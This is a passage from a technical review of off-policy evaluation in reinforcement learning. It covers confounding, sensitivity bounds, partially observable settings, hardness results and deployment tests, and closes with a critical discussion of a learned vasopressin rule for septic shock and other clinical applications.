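The methods for Markov decision processes assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Real records can violate this assumption in two ways, which need different remedies. Under unmeasured confounding, the decision-maker used information that affected the outcome but is missing from the record. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and not write it down. In an unconfounded partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decisions used only recorded information, but the record gives an incomplete or noisy picture of the true state. For example, a program may set doses from blood tests that only hint at the stage of the disease.

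Importance sampling may need an enormous number of trajectories to converge to the right answer with the program's data, but with the doctor's data it converges to the wrong answer, so collecting more of the same data would not correct the error.

### Unmeasured confounding

Suppose the hospital's file in the mild/severe example has no severity column. Of its 1,000 patients, 500 received the drug, and 290 of those recovered. All three basic estimators then converge to 0.58 instead of the true 0.70. A hospital where the drug cures 58% of patients, regardless of severity, could produce the same file, so any estimator would give the same answer for both hospitals.

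Uehara and colleagues describe three responses: bounds from a sensitivity model, proxy variables in confounded Markov decision processes (MDPs), and methods for partially observable MDPs. They warn that all three rely on assumptions that may be hard to check in practice.

### Bounds from a sensitivity model

A sensitivity model limits how strongly the unrecorded factor $u$ can have influenced the decisions. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compare the true odds of an action with the odds visible in the record:

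$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s))}\ \le\ \Gamma$$

In the hospital's file, the recorded odds of treatment are 50:50. If $\Gamma$ is 4, each patient's true chance of treatment was between 0.2 and 0.8, so the correct weight for a treated patient is between 1.25 and 5. The weights must also average 2 among the treated, because those 500 patients represent all 1,000. The value is lowest if every cured patient has a weight of 1.25, which gives 290 × 1.25/1,000 = 0.36. It is highest if every uncured patient has that weight, because the cured patients' weights then average 2.54, which gives 290 × 2.54/1,000 = 0.74. Without the averaging rule, the upper limit would be an impossible 1.45.

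The interval from 0.36 to 0.74 contains the true value, 0.70, because the doctors' actual odds were 1:4 for mild cases and 4:1 for severe ones. An analyst who chose $\Gamma=2$ would get an interval from 0.435 to 0.685, which excludes the true value. With no limit on $\Gamma$, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.79, since the 290 cures are certain and anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients might have recovered with the drug.

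An analyst can't tell from the file which $\Gamma$ is right. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the choice as unresolved. It illustrates two ways to calibrate $\Gamma$, one based on the recorded variables and one on an instrument (explained below), but concludes that an application may still require expert knowledge. The analyst can also report the design sensitivity, which is the $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion changes. Suppose the hospital's current practice cures half of all patients. The estimate of 0.58 then favours the new rule, but the lower bound falls to 0.50 at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.4, so fairly mild confounding could account for the whole apparent advantage.

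Small amounts of confounding compound over a sequence of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which half of all patients do well whatever the doctors do, and the doctors choose action 1 slightly more often for those patients. The paper defines $\Gamma$ as the largest ratio between the odds of receiving an action for two patients with the same record. (The mild/severe hospital has a $\Gamma$ of 16.) If $\Gamma$ is only 1.2 and there are 20 decisions, standard methods converge to a success rate of 86% for always choosing action 1, when the true rate is 50%.

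To get useful bounds, Namkoong and colleagues assume that confounding affects only one decision, at a known step. In their main example, sepsis, unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure may influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. Their lower bound comes from a regression that penalises overprediction $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underprediction, which makes its predictions pessimistic. In a simulator with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, the bounds showed that starting antibiotics was better up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6, whereas a cruder bound, which divides every positive return by $\Gamma$, became inconclusive at 1.75. Beyond about ten decisions, too few recorded trajectories resembled the evaluation policy for the estimates to be reliable.

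Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step of an endless process, but they assume that earlier actions don't affect the unrecorded factor. This assumption usually holds for a patient's socio-economic status, but not for frailty that worsens under treatment.

### Proxies for the missing variable

Extra measurements can sometimes narrow the interval to a single value. In a confounded MDP, a hidden factor affects both the action and its result, but the recorded states still have the Markov property. Some methods for this setting use an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, randomly assigning patients to doctors who prescribe more or less readily could provide an instrument. It would fail if the doctors who prescribe more readily also gave better care in other ways, which the prescribing data alone may not reveal.

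Other methods use negative controls, which are proxies for the hidden factor that have no direct link to either the treatment or the outcome. Suppose every patient in the hospital took a test for severity yesterday and another today, before treatment. Each test is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the doctors judge severity for themselves without looking at the results. Among treated patients, the cure rate is 0.524 if yesterday's test indicated a severe case and 0.70 if it indicated a mild one. The share for whom today's test indicates a severe case is 0.765 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The analyst looks for a score $x$ for a "severe" result today and a score $y$ for a "mild" one, such that the average scores match both cure rates:

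$$0.765x+0.235y=0.524,\qquad 0.5x+0.5y=0.70$$

The solution is about $x=0.37$ and $y=1.03$. Today's test gives each result for half of all patients, so the average score is 0.70, the true value. The scores compensate for the test's mistakes, so that they average 0.9 over mild patients and 0.5 over severe ones. They are not cure rates, so one can exceed 1. Treating today's result as the true severity would give 0.61.

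*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) extends this idea to sequences in which the behaviour policy depends on a hidden state. Observations from successive steps serve as the two proxies. For each action, the matrix of probabilities of the current observation given the previous one must be invertible, and there must be at least as many possible observations as hidden states. If the hidden state is drawn independently at every step, the previous observation carries no information about the current state and the method fails. When the matrix is nearly singular, inverting it magnifies sampling noise, so the method may require a very large sample. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

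### Partial observability without confounding

These methods don't transfer directly to the dosing program, because they assume that the recorded decisions depended on the hidden state itself. Treating the program's whole recorded history as the state doesn't help either. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions for OPE* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) points out that this brings back the curse of horizon. Many histories may lead to the same stage of the disease, but the analyst cannot see which ones do.

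Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, avoid the product of weights by scoring the recorded future, much as the hospital's analyst scored today's test. Let $f_h$ be all observations and actions from step $h$ onward. A future-dependent value function $V$ is any function whose average, for each hidden state $s_h$, equals the evaluation policy's expected future reward from that state:

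$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[V(f_h)\mid s_h]=v^{\pi_e}(s_h)$$

The analyst can't check this equation, because $s_h$ is hidden, but can check a consequence of it for each recorded history $\tau_h$ before step $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\bigl[\eta_h\{r_h+V(f_{h+1})\}-V(f_h)\mid\tau_h\bigr]=0$$

Here $\eta_h$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action at step $h$ alone. A minimax search finds a $V$ that approximately satisfies the equation, and the average of $V(f_1)$ over the recorded trajectories estimates the policy's value. In the simplest version, the evaluation policy depends only on the current observation.

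The scores can still be exponentially large. Zhang and Jiang note that one valid $V$ is the total future reward multiplied by all the remaining probability ratios, as in importance sampling. They show that two coverage conditions keep the scores from growing this large. One of them, outcome coverage, means that the recorded futures distinguish the hidden states well enough for moderate scores to work. If two stages of a disease led to nearly the same test results but very different rewards under the new policy, the scores would have to be huge.

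Belief coverage requires the recorded histories to produce sufficiently varied beliefs, where a belief is the set of probabilities of the hidden states given a history. If every history left the two stages equally likely, a $V$ that was too high by 1 for one stage and too low by 1 for the other would pass every check, because the two errors would cancel. They would no longer cancel if the evaluation policy brought most patients to just one of those stages.

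### Can a fitted model do better?

In their review, Uehara and colleagues asked whether a model-based method, which estimates how the hidden state evolves and then simulates the evaluation policy, could escape the curse of horizon and learn from a single trajectory. Zhang and Jiang (2025) answer much of the question about the horizon in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*. They call a method model-free if it looks up the evaluation policy's action probabilities only for histories in the data, and they prove that no such method can evaluate general history-dependent policies with a polynomial number of trajectories.

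The proof uses an environment that the analyst fully knows. Two policies behave identically except after an unbroken run of action L, when one makes a final choice that earns 1 and the other makes one that earns 0. Both policies always produce that run, but if the data come from choosing actions by coin flip, the run becomes half as common with each additional step. When the run is long, a model-free method will therefore almost never have data on the one history where the policies differ. A model-based method can simulate each policy in the known environment and calculate its reward.

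Zhang and Jiang's own method starts from a finite class of candidate models that includes the true one. It discards candidates whose observations say too little about the hidden state, picks the remaining model that makes the data most likely, and simulates the evaluation policy in it. Its error is at most of order

$$H^2C^2C_{\mathcal A}C_{\mathcal H}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}$$

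where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of candidates, $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure, and $C$, $C_{\mathcal A}$ and $C_{\mathcal H}$ measure how informative the observations are, how rare the rarest action is and how varied the beliefs are. The table shows when polynomial data suffice, given good coverage. "Revealing" means that observations carry enough information about the hidden state, either at the current step alone or over the whole recorded future.

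| Behaviour policy | Evaluation policy | Model-free methods | Fitted model, current observation revealing | Fitted model, only the whole future revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Memoryless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memoryless | History-dependent | No | Yes | Yes |
| History-dependent | History-dependent | No | Yes | Open in 2025; now known to be no |

The guarantees also require candidate models with the right kind of hidden states. In one of Zhang and Jiang's examples, a candidate reproduces the true environment's observable behaviour exactly but has far more hidden states. Maximum likelihood can then require exponentially many trajectories to choose this candidate over an incorrect one. This matters in practice because nobody can count hidden states directly.

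Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, settled the open case and verified the main proofs in the proof assistant Lean. In Jajoo's example, an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical, and the lane it finishes in affects the reward. At each step, the agent either continues or passes through one of two gates, each leading to a known lane. The only unknown is which lane the agent is in after continuing at the first step. The evaluation policy always continues, so its value is either 0.25 or 0.75, depending on that lane.

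The behaviour policy tends to repeat the last gate it used, so its later actions give some evidence about the current lane, which satisfies the revealing condition. But passing through a gate erases all evidence about the first step. With 24 steps, only about one trajectory in 22,000 avoids every gate, so the best possible estimator needs 143,982 trajectories to be right 90% of the time, compared with 43 for four steps. If the data included the lane after the first step, four trajectories would be enough at any horizon.

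Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing After Overwriting*, prove a similar result in which the data needed grow like $4^{H-1}$, even though the observations alone are enough to reveal the hidden state. They attribute the difficulty to the revealing condition, which averages over all histories that end in the same hidden state. A behaviour policy with memory acts differently after different histories, so this average can be wrong about what follows a particular one. In a three-step example, the chance that the final observation is 1 after one particular history is 0.300, but the averaged prediction is 0.388. A polynomial amount of data is enough again if scores like those of Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues are correct after every history and have a moderate mean square.

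All these results assume many independent trajectories, so they leave open the part of the review's question about learning from a single one. In Jajoo's example, a single trajectory could never be enough, because the step that matters happens only once.

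## Can an estimate from old data justify deploying a learned policy?

Uehara and colleagues write that where experiments are costly, risky or unethical, a new policy must be evaluated on past data before anyone tries it, and that a reliable measure of the estimate's uncertainty can be crucial. On this view, a good estimate justifies trying the policy. Whether it can also justify deploying the policy without a trial depends on how far the estimate and its stated uncertainty can be trusted.

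### The deployment test

A new policy passes the basic test if the lower confidence limit for its value is above the current policy's value. Suppose again that the hospital's current practice cures half of all patients. With 1,000 records, the best estimator puts the "always treat" policy at 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.74, so the policy passes. With 30 records, the same estimate would have an interval from about 0.47 to 0.93, and the policy would fail for lack of evidence, even though it is just as good. The current policy's value is usually an estimate too, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference between the two policies' values and check that it lies above zero.

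Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, applies this standard to policies learned from hospital records, arguing that nobody should deploy one without certifying, at a stated confidence level, that it improves on the status quo. Steier also recommends that, if the data cover the new policy poorly, the analyst report an interval and delay deployment until more data are available.

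Coverage needs checking because poor coverage can make an interval too narrow. In the 20-week coin-flip example, an analyst would compute a standard error of 1 or 2 when the true one was 14.5. One simple check is the effective sample size, $n\bar w^2/\overline{w^2}$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight and $\overline{w^2}$ is the average squared weight. In the hospital example, it is 320 out of 1,000 patients, or 32% of the sample. In the coin-flip example, the share computed from the true averages is about one in a million. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, suggest discarding estimated marginal ratios for which this share is below 1% or 5%.

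For sequences of decisions, analysts often compute intervals with the bootstrap. They generate many artificial datasets from the real one, repeat the estimate on each, and measure how much the results vary. The usual version samples whole trajectories with replacement. Sampling single steps is less reliable because it ignores the dependence between steps in the same trajectory. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead count how often each action led from one state to another, build a model from these counts, and use it to simulate new trajectories. This also works with fragments of trajectories. In simulations of two small environments, the method gave narrower intervals and more accurate variance estimates in most settings. Its guarantees require finitely many states and actions and a large sample.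 The simulated trajectories contain only transitions that occur in the data, so the interval cannot reflect unrecorded events, such as a drug reaction missing from the data.

If the interval is too wide, the analyst may be able to buy more evidence. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies paying for judgements from experts or language models about what would have happened under actions that were not taken. These judgements enter only the reward model of the doubly robust estimator, so errors in them cause no bias if the behaviour policy is known and gave every relevant action some chance. The method cut the mean squared error by 21% in a synthetic clinical problem, about as much as adding a quarter more records would, and by 11% in an education problem annotated by a language model.

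### Why cross-validation does not pick the best estimator

A confidence interval describes the sampling error of one estimator with one set of settings, but the analyst also has to choose the method, the function class and settings such as the size of a neural network. In ordinary prediction, analysts can make these choices by cross-validation, fitting each candidate on part of the data and checking which one best predicts the rest. This fails for a Q-function because the data don't contain its true values, which are expected total rewards under a policy that nobody followed.

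Comparing candidate Q-functions by the average squared gap between each prediction and the recorded reward plus the prediction for the next state can favor the wrong one, even with unlimited data. Suppose a treatment has two steps and the only reward comes at the end. After the first step, half of the patients have improved and will earn 10, while the others will earn 0. The true Q-function is 5 at the start, 10 for improved patients and 0 for the rest. Another candidate predicts 4, 7.5 and 2.5. The true function has gaps of 5 at the first step and 0 at the second, so its score is 12.5. The other candidate has a lower score of 6.75, although it puts the policy's value at 4 instead of 5. Its predictions for the two kinds of patient are closer together, so the randomness of the next state adds less to its score.

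The Bellman tournament of van der Laan and colleagues compares candidates in pairs. It multiplies each candidate's gap by the difference between that candidate and another, averages the products, and then takes the absolute value. As in minimax Q-learning, these averages are zero for the true Q-function, apart from sampling noise. In the example, comparing the rival with the true function gives the rival an average of about 3.6, so the tournament picks the true function. The full method subtracts a penalty so that comparison with a poor candidate cannot distort a good candidate's score.

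Benchmarks test such methods on simulated robots, where researchers can run each policy and measure its true value. Voloshin and colleagues judged estimators by mean squared error in 2019, and Fu and colleagues by how well they ranked policies in 2021. Van der Laan and colleagues tested on 120 settings of a simulated hopping robot, half of them with poor coverage, each with 15 candidate Q-functions. They also used 220 settings from DeepOPE, a benchmark with policies for four simulated robots, and fitted 60 candidates for each. The table shows the average error in the policy's value after selection.

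| Selection method | Hopping robot, in reward units | Hopping robot with poor coverage | DeepOPE, as a share of the range of policy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tournament, without importance weights | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Older tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared gap | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Both tournaments clearly beat the squared gap, but the DeepOPE errors are very large. Someone who knew the range of policy values and always guessed its midpoint would never be off by more than 0.5. Better selection cannot help much if all the candidates are poor, and these averages don't separate the error due to the candidates from the error due to the choice among them.

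### The best of many policies looks better than it is

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also biases that estimate upward. Suppose 20 policies are all worth exactly 0.70, and each gets an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.02. The highest estimate will average about 0.74. If the current policy is also worth 0.70, there is a 40% chance that at least one new policy passes the deployment test, although none is an improvement. Estimates from the same records usually have correlated errors, which weakens the effect but rarely removes it.

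One remedy is to choose the winning policy on one set of records and estimate its value on another. Another is to widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. With 20 policies, the lower limit should be about 0.06 below the estimate instead of 0.04. The same precaution applies to a learning algorithm, because it also searches through many policies. For example, *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) uses one part of a sepsis dataset to learn policies and the other part to evaluate them. The cross-fitting described earlier is not enough by itself, because it separates the data used to fit the reward model from the data used for the estimate. The policy may still have been chosen using all the data.

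Where trials are possible, off-policy evaluation can serve to draw up a shortlist. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe this as the practical workflow: estimates remove the harmful candidates, and online experiments choose among the remaining $k$. An estimator that overrates bad policies is then more dangerous than one that underrates good ones, even if their mean squared errors are equal. To measure this, Kiyohara and colleagues propose

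$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\text{value of the best shortlisted policy}-\text{value of the behaviour policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' values}}$$

Suppose the behaviour policy has a value of 0.50. A shortlist with true values of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66 scores about 12, while one with 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 scores 1.6, because the trial would expose some patients to a policy worse than current practice. Across seven simulated control tasks, ranking estimators by this ratio sometimes gave similar results to ranking them by mean squared error (a correlation of 0.83 on one task) and sometimes did not (−0.20 on another).

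However, the measure wrongly treats unusually good policies as a risk too. A shortlist with values of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70 scores only about 4, although every policy on it is at least as good as the best one on the list that scores 12. The formula also requires the policies' true values, so researchers can use it to compare estimators in a simulator, but a hospital can't use it to measure the risk of its own shortlist.

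### A learned rule for septic shock

In septic shock, an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors usually give norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but the best time to add it is uncertain. In the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, *JAMA*, 2025). They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule's output is either to start vasopressin or to wait.

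In the 227 other hospitals, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and usually at a lower dose of norepinephrine. The study used weighted importance sampling, which is the self-normalised estimator from the first section applied to sequences of decisions. On all the test data, the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52, so it passes the deployment test. On the 628 California patients alone, the difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129, so that group is too small to show whether the rule is better. A separate regression linked treatment that agreed with the rule to lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

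The records provide limited evidence about the rule because the doctors' practice differed so much from it. The doctors started vasopressin at some point in 2,362 patients for whom the rule would also have started it, but the hour matched in only 338. The rule would never have started it in 1,333 of the patients from the other hospitals, some of whom did not receive it from their doctors either. At most about 1,670 of the 10,217 patients were treated exactly as the rule prescribes, and only the 338 provide evidence about starting the drug at the hour the rule chooses. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a May 2025 appraisal on a critical-care review site, objects that the evaluation gives too little weight to cases where the rule and the doctors disagree, which are probably the difficult ones. It also criticises the learning method for allowing, without penalty, actions that doctors never took in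 similar situations.

Critics also question the reward. The rule loses 20 points for a death but gains 1 point for each hour of survival, plus points for better blood pressure and other measurements. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who dies after 44 hours in intensive care gets the same score as one who recovers enough to leave after 24, because 44 points for survival minus 20 for death is 24. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, also note that the small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the reward's components equal weight, or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, the findings were no longer statistically significant.

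Unmeasured confounding is another concern. The data omit the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues also miss information about antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain away the odds ratio if it raised the chance of treatment that followed the rule and the risk of death by 46% each. By the same formula, increases of about 27% would be enough to bring the upper confidence limit to "no effect".

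Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give some reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval (0.87 to 1.04) that includes no effect. This doesn't refute OVISS, which concerns when to start the drug, because the trials mainly tested whether it helps. Murray and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is appropriate for generating hypotheses but cannot replace prospective testing, and Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for randomised trials before bedside use. The Bottom Line would welcome a real-world test with a human checking the rule's decisions. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

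### Several estimators, and language-model policies

More recent medical papers often report several estimators. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses three. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), Weng, Lee and colleagues compare policies for setting ventilators using four estimators: simulation from a fitted model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. They report that policies did better when the input included doctors' notes with repeated text removed.

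When estimators agree, a fault in one of them is less likely to explain the result. But agreement does not protect against faults they share, such as a missing variable or a badly chosen reward. In Weng and colleagues' study, the reward is based on blood oxygen, with penalties for aggressive ventilator settings. All four estimators could be right about that reward without directly measuring survival.

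Importance weights require the probability of each action, which a language model's free-text recommendation does not provide. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) solves this by limiting the model's output to five levels of blood-pressure drugs and five levels of fluids. The model, trained to imitate doctors, then gives an exact probability for each of the 25 combinations. The system draws several candidates from these probabilities, and a separate value model picks the highest-ranked one. The probability of each final choice can still be calculated. For example, if the top-ranked treatment has a probability of 0.2 and the system draws four candidates, it chooses that treatment with probability $1-0.8^4$, or 0.59.

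On held-out intensive-care records, the doubly robust estimate of this policy's value was 0.214 higher than that of the doctors' estimated policy, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave the new policy a higher value. The policy therefore passes the deployment test if the usual assumptions about the records hold. The state contains 20 recorded variables, so anything else that influenced both treatment and survival could bias the comparison. Pei and colleagues also note that drawing candidate treatments from a model of doctors' behaviour does not guarantee that the data cover every treatment the policy selects.

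### What an average leaves out

A policy can raise the average cure rate while harming some patients. Suppose 60% of the hospital's severe patients recover without the drug, compared with 50% of those who take it. Treating everyone could still raise the overall cure rate from 0.50 to 0.70 if it helps mild patients enough. Separate estimates for mild and severe patients would reveal the harm if the records include severity and enough patients of each kind.

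Rare harm is harder to detect. If the drug kills one treated patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 treated patients in the hospital's file died from it. Even if one did, the death would change the average by far less than the ±0.04 margin of error. The analyst can estimate the risk directly by setting the reward to 1 for a fatal reaction and 0 otherwise, but with the hospital's weights, estimating a risk of 0.1% to within 0.04 percentage points would take about 78,000 patients. SharpeRatio@$k$ does not address this problem, because it measures differences between policies' average values and ignores differences between patients under one policy.

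An estimate also applies only to the conditions under which the data were collected. If the share of mild cases fell from 50% to 20%, the value of treating everyone would drop from 0.70 to 0.58. The analyst could correct for that by reweighting the two groups, because the cure rate within each group would stay the same. If the infection became resistant to the drug, the cure rates themselves would change, and the analyst could not work out the new rates by reweighting the old records.

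Finally, the estimated value assumes that people follow the policy. Murray and colleagues list doctors' reluctance to rely on algorithms among the factors that only a study of real use can measure. If the hospital's doctors ignored the new rule for a random half of their patients and treated them as before, the cure rate would rise only from 0.50 to 0.60.
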